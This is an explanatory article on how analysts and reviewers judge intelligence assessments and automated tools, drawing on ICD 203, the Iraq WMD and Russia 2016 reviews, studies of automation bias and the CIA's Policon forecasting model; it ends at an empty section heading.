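# Trust in Automated Analysis in Intelligence Work: What Reviews and Tests Have Found

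## What intelligence analysts do, and what it means to trust a tool

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning information about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups into judgments that officials can use. The officials usually cannot look for themselves. At its most basic, writes Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, intelligence is a delegation by decision-makers of "their senses and sense-making". (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

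Agencies now delegate part of analysts' work to software, which finds objects in images, translates and summarises reporting, makes forecasts and drafts assessments. Automated analysis means any step of analysis that software carries out. An analyst who uses such a program has to decide how far to trust its answer, much as a policymaker has to decide how far to trust the analyst's report. Most of the public evidence on how well analysts make that decision comes from the United States, Britain and Israel, and a good deal more remains classified.

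### From a question to a finished report

The U.S. Intelligence Community has 18 member organisations. Its publication *How the IC Works* divides their work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Collectors bring in raw intelligence, which nobody has yet thoroughly examined. Analysts turn it into finished intelligence, a report with an assessment for decision-makers.

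The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 is a good case to follow because the intelligence agencies published more about their method than they usually do. In March 2021 President Joe Biden had the national security adviser ask them whether the virus had reached humans from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident. In their report that May, two agencies leaned towards an animal origin, one leaned towards a laboratory accident, and most thought they had too little information to choose. Biden (2021), in *Statement by President Joe Biden on the Investigation into the Origins*, told them to collect and analyse more information and report back in 90 days. Such follow-up is a normal part of the process. According to CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, the policymaker who asked the question reads the answer and may ask further questions.

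An annex to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) describes the agencies' work over the 90 days. At a first meeting they agreed on the core questions and discussed the main gaps in their knowledge, to guide the collectors. In June, analysts from across the community spent two days on an "analysis of competing hypotheses", marking each report as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The method works by finding evidence that rules out an explanation. The analysts found none they could use, because most of the reporting fitted both explanations and they judged the rest not credible.

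Before drafting began, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior intelligence officers who write for the whole community, held a debate to see how strong a case each side could make. The council then took its draft through four rounds of outside review. The comments in the annex are modest, such as a request to define more of the jargon.

Policymakers received the intelligence agencies' report on the origins of COVID-19 in August 2021. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, published the key takeaways on 27 August (ODNI, 2021). Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree on either explanation.

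In January 2025 the CIA changed its position and judged, with low confidence, that COVID most likely came from a laboratory. It based the change on a new analysis of intelligence it already had, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. A memorandum that the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit shows that four other agencies and the council still favoured an animal origin that month. Skilled people had read much the same evidence for years and still disagreed. There is no confirmed answer to check their judgments against, so a machine's answer to the same question would be just as hard to check.

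### The standards of ICD 203

When nobody knows the right answer, reviewers can still judge how analysts reached their view and how they expressed it. In the United States, the standards for this are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress required "proper analytic tradecraft" in a 2004 reform law. Analytic tradecraft means the methods and habits analysts use to turn information into judgments, such as weighing sources and testing alternatives. ODNI set the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

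ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, contains five standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions. They must keep political preferences out of their judgments. Their work must arrive in time for someone to act on it, and it must draw on all the relevant information available. Finally, it must show good tradecraft, which ODNI breaks down into nine further standards. In plain words, analysts should:

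1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are, including their age and any motive to mislead.
2. State how uncertain each major judgment is, and explain why.
3. Keep information, assumptions and judgments visibly apart.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Address what the reader needs to know and what the findings imply.
6. Put the main message first and argue for it clearly, acknowledging contrary evidence.
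7. Explain whether the judgment has changed since earlier reports.
8. Make the most accurate judgment possible, without avoiding hard calls for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts and images where they help.

For the second of these ODNI prescribes a vocabulary. Writers choose one of two sets of words, each tied to the same seven bands of probability:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
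|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported that judgment is. Confidence depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Someone who has tested a coin for a week can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. Because readers confuse the two, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

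In practice, analysts do not always follow the rule. In the COVID-19 report, most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered", which puts a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Another example is the council's April 2025 assessment of the Venezuelan government and the gang Tren de Aragua, which became public and which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in a federal appeals court with its *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025). The assessment ties several claims to their sources with the phrase "judging from DHS reporting" (Department of Homeland Security), as good tradecraft requires. But it also calls it "highly unlikely" that the gang coordinates large volumes of migrant smuggling. That phrase appears in neither set of terms, so readers have to guess that it means 5–20%.

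The same assessment contains a dissent from the FBI, which believed detained migrants who told interviewers that some Venezuelan officials were helping the gang. Other agencies thought the migrants had motives for saying so. In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington research centre, writes that such dissents are fairly common and that agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they collected themselves. She also discusses press reports that a senior ODNI official wanted the text rewritten so that nobody could use it against the president. An ODNI spokesperson called the story false. Harding considers it normal to ask analysts to look again at an assessment, but sees a problem when the request comes with pressure for a particular outcome.

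### Four kinds of automated analysis

ODNI wrote these standards with human analysts in mind, and it did not issue a separate directive on how the agencies govern and use AI, ICD 505, until January 2025. What counts as an error depends on the software's task.

**Detecting** means finding things in images or other sensor data, such as the aircraft parked at a foreign air base. The software can raise a false alarm or miss something, and misses are harder to catch. An analyst can often dismiss a false alarm quickly by opening the image, but a missed aircraft produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to open the image.

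**Translating and summarising** go wrong when the output changes the source's meaning, for example by dropping a "not", replacing one person's name with another's, or leaving out a caveat. Language models can also add material, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that they are prone to producing plausible content that is not factual. Comparing the output with the original would expose such errors, but an analyst who needed the translation may be unable to read the original.

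Forecasting attaches a probability to a future event, and a single forecast can hardly be shown to be wrong. If a program gives an event an 80% chance, the event should fail to happen one time in five. Errors show up only over many forecasts. If a program gives a hundred events an 80% chance each and only sixty happen, it was overconfident. Someone has to keep the forecasts and record the outcomes to find this out.

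**Drafting judgments** means using the software to write text for finished intelligence. A draft can contain any of the errors above. It can also include a conclusion that the sources do not support, use "likely" where the evidence justifies only "roughly even chance", present an assumption as reporting, or omit an alternative. The prose may still read well, and the COVID-19 case suggests that events may never expose the errors. *Judgment Under Tempo*, by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error".

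### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Engineers and psychologists studied trust in machines long before language models existed. The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which for an analyst means acting on a tool's output.

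Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. An analyst with ten thousand images to check in one morning may rely on a detector without trusting it much. Many studies only ask people to rate how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that these ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

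Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is at the task at hand. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See also consider how finely trust tracks differences in a tool's abilities. An analyst may have good reason to trust a program to find tanks in open desert but little reason to trust it to find tanks under trees, so a single level of trust in the program will be wrong in one place or the other. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from the same literature, that the tool's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Trusting a reliable tool because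 of its attractive display does not meet this condition.

For any single output there are four possible results:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance: a good answer goes to waste (the error of algorithm aversion) |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance: a mistake gets through (the error of automation bias) | Correct rejection |

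Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A detector that flags nothing has still given an output, which an analyst can wrongly accept. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Because these errors are opposites, a crude remedy for one makes the other worse. A stern general warning about AI, for example, may lead analysts to reject more good answers as well as more bad ones. A single wrong acceptance does not prove bias, because anyone who sensibly uses a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

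Measuring trust in a tool requires checking which answers people accept, as well as how often they accept them. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. One analyst accepts exactly those 900. Another accepts 900 at random, which on average means accepting 90 of the wrong answers and rejecting 90 of the right ones. Both accept 90% of the output of a tool that is 90% reliable, so both look perfectly calibrated. Only the first can tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability researchers now call "appropriate reliance".

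To measure trust in a tool, experimenters usually ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's, and then let them revise theirs. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design to derive two scores, one for how well people accept correct advice when their first answer was wrong and one for how well they resist wrong advice when their first answer was right. The method does not transfer easily to software that drafts judgments, because an analyst who starts from the machine's draft has no first answer to compare.

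In a question-answering experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played with two AI systems. They failed to take correct advice (under-reliance) in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them (over-reliance) in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates were much higher when the systems seemed to corroborate a wrong answer. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. Intelligence analysts also look for corroboration, and two programs built on similar data can easily make the same mistake.

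### Who checks

Four kinds of review supply most of the evidence on how analysts and their tools perform. The most routine is scoring reports. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports from all the agencies against the ICD 203 standards, and each agency must also run its own evaluation programme. Handy wrote *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis* soon after running the programme at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. Scorers can see immediately whether a report describes its sources and considers alternatives, but they can check its accuracy only after the facts are known, so a well-made report may score highly and turn out to be wrong.

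Investigators who review a failure already know what happened, and they work back through the files to find where the analysis went wrong. They can usually see far more material than a scorer does. But hindsight can bias their judgment, and they seldom examine cases where the same methods worked.

An inspector general is a legally independent official inside a US agency or department who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general check whether an agency follows the law and its own policies. For AI, that can mean asking whether the agency knows which tools it has and whether anyone tested them. These checks don't show whether a given answer was right.

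Governments also commission research, including experiments in which analysts use a tool whose errors the researchers already know. Only this kind of review can fill in all four cells of the table above. The general literature is least useful here, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined tested novices.

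## How reviews judge analysis: the Iraq and Russia assessments

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. Such estimates sum up the intelligence community's views for policymakers. Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and with high confidence that it had biological weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team that searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The group also found no stocks of biological agent.

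The first of two inquiries, by the Senate Intelligence Committee, produced a 511-page report in July 2004. Its main finding, quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), was that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting". A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb followed in March 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, distinguishes the analysts' wrong conclusion from their poor methods. Given Saddam Hussein's record, the commissioners thought it reasonable to suspect that he still had weapons. They faulted analysts for turning this suspicion into a presumption and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was.

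### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on why Iraq wanted a large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. US intelligence learned of the purchase in March 2001 and obtained samples after a seizure overseas. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, believed they were bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

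The WMD Commission examined two claims in the CIA's conclusion separately. One was that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, had told the CIA this, which made the agency's analysts more confident. But the tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq already used in its Nasser 81 rocket. Iraq had declared that use to international inspectors in 1996, and the Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. The Center's two main rocket analysts said they had not known the dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency declined on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

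The CIA's other claim, that the tubes suited centrifuges, was harder to settle. Every agency agreed that they could be used that way, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them for the CIA and found that they would work badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and the Department of Energy thought it highly unlikely that anyone would choose to build centrifuges this way. When a contractor's tests in January 2003 suggested that the tubes were too weak to spin fast enough, the CIA questioned the method. It then accepted a corrected result that supported its claim, but this did not persuade the Department of Energy.

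The same pattern appears in smaller matters. The estimate cites a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase had high priority. But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube made to looser tolerances. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts at the CIA and the Ground Intelligence Center called this a cover story. The commissioners wrote that analysts had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved".

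According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee had likewise concluded that the information the agencies had at the time indicated the tubes were for a rocket programme. Excerpts on the website OnTheIssues show that the committee also sided with the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented from the nuclear judgment as a whole.

The Department of Energy's experts were right about the tubes, the most important piece of evidence, but the department still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the regrouping of Iraqi nuclear scientists, and reports about African uranium that turned out to come from forged documents. Even after the war, not every fact fit the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality, locally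 made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### Curveball

The judgment on biological weapons rested mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service questioned him, refused to let Americans do so, and passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence arm, sent the rest of the intelligence community almost 100 reports from him.

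American assessments grew firmer as one source's reports came in. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In the estimate a year later, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

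Investigators found that nobody had properly checked the source, Curveball. Defense HUMINT officials told them that their service was only a "conduit" and that validating him was up to the analysts. But analysts can only test whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and in line with other reporting, not whether the source was where he said he was or what he stood to gain. The Senate committee called the service's position a "serious lapse", and the WMD Commission agreed. Software can also go unchecked if its users assume that the buyers have tested it and the buyers assume that users will check its output.

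Analysts also saw warnings and discounted them. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's mobile plants supposedly used, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. His defenders could point to the technical detail of his account and to other sources who seemed to confirm it.

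The confirmation was weak. Three other people had supplied one report each about mobile facilities. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. Another retracted his story in 2003. The estimate nevertheless attributes the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources" and describes Curveball as "credible". Its drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally take the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

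The last chance to catch the error came that winter. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. At a meeting on 19 December, one of the chief's subordinates argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst argued that it should. The official running the meeting regarded the analyst as the master of the case, and the analyst prevailed. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had not heard about these doubts, used Curveball's claims before the United Nations. The CIA recalled the reporting in May 2004.

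The commissioners also looked for political pressure. The analysts all told them it had not changed any of their judgments, and the commissioners concluded that scarce intelligence and poor tradecraft explained the errors.

### From the inquiries to ICD 203

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trace the reforms that followed to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the Senate report came out but before the WMD Commission (2005) had finished its work. The law made someone in the new ODNI responsible for checking that finished intelligence is timely, objective and well made, and required detailed reviews of it. It also required an official to handle analysts' complaints about bias or political interference. According to ODNI, that official, the Analytic Ombuds, now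 surveys analysts on whether their agencies preserve objectivity.

The law did not define good tradecraft, but ICD 203 set out nine standards for it. Several closely match the failures in the Iraq estimate. Under these standards, analysts would have had to describe the quality of their sources, which would have meant explaining the word "credible". They would have had to separate assumptions from evidence, and so label Iraq's supposed deception as an assumption. They would also have had to assess alternatives, which would have given them good reason to get the specifications of the Italian rocket.

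### Three reviews of one sentence about Putin

On 6 December 2016 President Barack Obama ordered an assessment of Russian interference in that year's election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, produced it. The most highly classified version is dated 30 December, and ODNI released a public one on 6 January 2017. Later reviewers argued mainly about one judgment, that President Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI held it with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

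Three official reviews have since examined that judgment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the fourth volume of a bipartisan inquiry, came out in 2020 with heavy redactions. CBS News reported that Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee began their own review in 2017 and finished it in 2020. According to the cover note of their *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025), the CIA held the report until Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard declassified it in July 2025. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director under Trump, ordered the third review, the agency's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), in May 2025 and received it in June.

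| | Senate committee, 2020 | CIA analysts, June 2025 | House majority staff, released July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they examined** | The finished intelligence behind the assessment; interviews with drafters, managers and agency heads | CIA material already given to congressional inquiries; the raw intelligence behind one key report | The raw reports cited as sources; over 1,000 documents in all; 20 interviews |
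| **The assessment as a whole** | Sound, with no significant tradecraft problems | Defensible, and much of it strong | Most judgments sound |
| **The "aspired" judgment** | Supported; both confidence levels reasonable | Plausible, but did not merit high confidence | In breach of six analytic standards |

The column on the House staff relies partly on Pentchoukov (2025), who reported the staff's criticism that the judgment did not properly describe the quality and credibility of its sources. All three groups of reviewers accepted most of the assessment.

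The CIA's reviewers objected to the high confidence level attached to the "aspired" judgment. By the assessment's own definition, high confidence generally requires high-quality information from multiple sources, but for this judgment the assessment emphasised one highly classified CIA report. Without that report, the judgment rested on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the inference that harming Hillary Clinton in a two-candidate race meant helping Trump. The reviewers found this reasoning sensible, but it was still an inference. They considered the NSA's moderate confidence more consistent with ICD 203.

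The reviewers also found that the assessment quoted part of a report in support of another judgment but left out a part that conflicted with this one. The omitted passage suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, as did a small body of other credible reporting that the assessment did not cite. The key report contained a clause so ambiguous that, in a senior operations officer's words, "five people read it five ways". The reviewers therefore went back to the raw intelligence and concluded that the assessment's reading fitted it best.

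The Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA reviewers had much the same facts about how quickly the Russia assessment was written, but judged them differently. The main CIA authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree it formally with other agencies. The committee accepted that the deadline was one reason nobody ran a formal analysis of competing hypotheses, but still found the tradecraft proper. The CIA reviewers counted the lack of alternative scenarios as a fault. They quoted the national intelligence officer for Russia, who said more time would have allowed analysts to explore alternatives and contrary evidence more fully.

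There was a similar split over pressure from above. Witnesses told the Senate committee that they had been free to argue and that nobody had pushed them towards a conclusion, and drafters told the CIA the same. But the CIA's reviewers noted that John Brennan, then the agency's director, had written to the workforce one business day before the only coordination meeting to say that the agency heads already strongly agreed on the nature and intent of Russia's interference. The reviewers thought this risked stifling debate. They also objected that the agency heads had shut the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau out of the work entirely.

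The reviews disagree more sharply about the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia by the former British intelligence officer Christopher Steele. The FBI wanted it in the assessment. Pages of the Senate report that were declassified later describe an argument between an FBI official who wanted the material included in the text and a CIA official who wanted it left out or at least moved to an annex (Senate Intelligence Committee). It ended up as a two-page annex to the most classified version. The committee found that the assessment did not use the dossier in its body or to support any judgment. The CIA's reviewers noted that the main text lists a reference to the annex as the fourth supporting point for the "aspired" judgment. In their view, this treated unsubstantiated claims as evidence, even though a disclaimer in the annex said that analysts had not used them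 to reach their conclusions.

The way officials presented the two 2025 reviews caused as much argument as the findings. Gabbard's office published the House report under the headline *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) and said it showed how the Obama administration had manufactured the assessment. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) calls the accusation of a treasonous conspiracy baseless and an attempt to distract the public. Obama's spokesman said nothing in an earlier batch of documents undercut the conclusion that Russia had tried to influence the election. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Obama officials that year, the Daily Herald reported.

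The CIA review drew criticism too. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) stressed that the review concentrated on one sentence of the assessment, and accused CIA Director Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the reviewers had found no reason to retract the judgment. The CIA (2025) said that career professionals with decades of experience had conducted the review.

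In Iraq, a search eventually showed which analysts had been right. No search can establish what Putin hoped for in 2016, so reviewers of the Russia assessment could only ask how well the evidence supported its judgment. They differed partly on how much an assessment can rely on a single well-placed source, and ICD 203 sets no numerical threshold for this.

### Scoring reports, and whether scorers agree

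Inquiries like these are rare and slow, but ODNI routinely scores finished reports on a rating scale based on ICD 203. For most standards, scorers rate the report poor, fair, good or excellent, using written descriptions of what each level requires. For the accuracy standard, they record only whether a judgment is unclear, conditional or unconditional.

A score is useful only if it depends more on the report than on the person reading it. Marcoci and colleagues tested this with 15 doctoral students or holders of a higher degree in the humanities, all with experience marking essays. The raters spent two hours learning the scale, comparing their marks on sample reports and settling differences. Each then scored the same 64 reports over four working days, without discussing them. The reports dealt with four invented intelligence problems, and junior intelligence analysts wrote some of them.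 The researchers dropped the standard about changes from earlier judgments because there were none.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than from differences between raters or from chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or above are good.

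| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good, barely |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

With a single rater, nearly two-thirds of the variation had nothing to do with the report. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness tends to cancel another's leniency. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For *r* = 0.366, it predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the experiment found.

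Marcoci and colleagues concluded that a reliable check needs at least three raters. Three is a minimum because some trios did much worse than average (the 95% interval was 0.42 to 0.80) and real reports are harder to judge. ODNI already has several people score each report, but a single reviewer's score in the agencies' own checks deserves little weight. Dropping the standard on maps and charts, on which raters agreed least, improved reliability without adding raters. Three raters then reached a reliability of 0.76, almost as good as six using the full scale.

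The raters' complaints may explain why agreement was low. Some felt they were ticking boxes, because a report could earn marks for putting its assumptions under a separate heading, however weak they were. Others noticed that a report scored "fair" if it stated a probability without explaining it, but lost marks if it tried to explain the probability and made a mistake, so an analyst who learns how the scale works might reasonably explain less.

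These raters had never used the scale before. Experienced government scorers might apply it more consistently, but they would also face harder reports, and Marcoci and colleagues left open which effect would be larger. The study also did not test whether the scores were right, and fifteen people can agree closely about a report while all misjudging the quality of its reasoning.

### Does tradecraft make judgments more accurate?

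Reviewers tend to assume that better tradecraft leads to better answers. The Iraq case seems to support this plausible assumption, but a single failure cannot prove it. An experiment can test whether a technique helps by giving a problem with a known answer to analysts who use the technique and to similar analysts who do not.

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the agencies used on the origins of COVID-19, more directly than any other technique. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. They found mixed evidence that it does, and signs that it could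 make judgments less consistent and less accurate. The trained analysts also skipped some of its steps, so the poor results may be partly due to how people use it.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Afterwards, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these two steps cut the average error by 61%.

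This fits a broader criticism by Mandel and Tetlock (2018) in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence agencies concentrate on bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and almost ignore noise, the random scatter between judgments. Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise, whether they are estimating probabilities or scoring reports. Mandel and Tetlock also object that training warns analysts about overconfidence, when recent studies have found them underconfident in strategic forecasts and experimental tasks. More warnings could then make their assessments vaguer without making them more accurate.

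The experiments with competing hypotheses tested one technique on small groups, using well-defined problems with calculable answers. They do not show that it is useless to describe sources honestly or separate evidence from assumption. A policymaker who knew how heavily the judgment about Iraq's biological weapons relied on Curveball could have given it less weight, even if the analysts had not changed their minds. But a completed matrix of hypotheses is not evidence that the conclusion is right.

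### What the reviewers needed to see

ODNI's scorers can work from the finished report, but the investigators needed far more. The WMD Commission had access to every document the agencies had used to reach their judgments on Iraq, including articles from the president's daily briefing. The commission and its staff also interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. The estimate contains no sign that a CIA officer had proposed checking the Italian rocket, or that anyone had noticed the wall.

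In the first draft of the Russia assessment, the "aspired" judgment was part of a broader finding about three Russian goals. Everyone at the coordination meeting was comfortable with high confidence in the other two, which were to undermine faith in the democratic process and to damage Clinton. The third became a separate judgment only when some participants objected, and on its own it looked much weaker. The CIA reviewers could follow this change because they knew what the draft had contained. They needed the source files to find the omitted passage and check the ambiguous clause.

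Reviewers without full access have to take more on trust. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that it had relied on the agencies to report the most sensitive information accurately. The House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) describes about 1,400 hours of work on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a CIA vault and partly with thick paper notebooks that nobody could search electronically. The staff could verify each citation but could not search the agencies' raw reporting, so they could not find relevant reports that nobody had cited or handed over. The FBI also refused to let them interview its working-level analysts.

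Interviews are most useful soon after the event. The CIA routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but officers considered the Russia assessment too politically sensitive at the time, and the agency waited more than eight years to review it. Even two years can be too long. When the WMD Commission asked why the doubts about Curveball had never reached Powell, the CIA officer who had argued against Curveball said she had taken her concerns to the head of the agency's clandestine service, but he did not recall the meeting.

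## The CIA's forecasting models and the scoring of machine forecasts

Reviewers of the Iraq and Russia assessments had to reconstruct the analysts' reasoning afterwards. A forecast of a dated event is simpler to check, because it can be recorded and later compared with what happened. In the 1980s the CIA began checking forecasts from Policon, a computer model of political decisions, in this way, and compared the results with its own analysts' forecasts.

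The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita devised the model behind Policon. The CIA also used a related program called FACTIONS, but the published accuracy figures are for Policon. Such programs departed from normal practice. In a CIA paper that predates Policon, Richards Heuer, then head of the agency's methods and forecasting division, wrote that the agency had "made only a small beginning" in bringing quantitative methods into daily political analysis. The State and Defense departments had done even less, and usually contracted such work out as research.

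### How Policon worked

Analysts began with one policy question and placed the possible answers along a numbered line. They then listed the actors, the people and groups able to affect the decision, and gave each actor three numbers. According to *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), these were the actor's current position on the issue, its potential influence over the outcome, and its salience, or how much it focuses on the issue.

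The CIA studied, among other issues, what the Philippines would do about American military bases. The table below shows a simplified version of such a problem, with invented actors and numbers. A position of 0 means closing all the bases and 100 means keeping them all. Each actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
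| Opposition party | 20 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| President | 40 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Army | 80 | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Business groups | 90 | 30 | 50% | 15 |

A first estimate of the outcome is the position with no majority of the weight on either side. The total weight is 178, so a majority needs more than 89. The actors who want to keep more bases than the president wants have a combined weight of 78, and the opposition party, which wants fewer, has a weight of 40. Neither side has a majority, so the predicted outcome is the president's position, which is also 40.

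Policon then simulated bargaining using game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. In each of several rounds, the program estimated what each actor stood to gain by pressing others to change position or by giving way, and adjusted the positions accordingly.

The forecast depends heavily on the numbers the analysts supply, which are their own opinions. If an analyst rates the army's influence at 100 instead of 70, its weight rises to 90 and the total to 205. The army and the business groups then have a majority between them, and the predicted outcome jumps from 40 to 80.

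Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with the models, saw this as an advantage. In passages that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Feder wrote that country experts could provide the data from their own observations, and that the way they did so made it easier to consider alternative outcomes. Analysts could also change an input to see how much it mattered. If the predicted policy was far from what a prime minister wanted, the government might fall, and Feder wrote that his colleagues had foreseen several collapses this way.

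### Feder's evaluation

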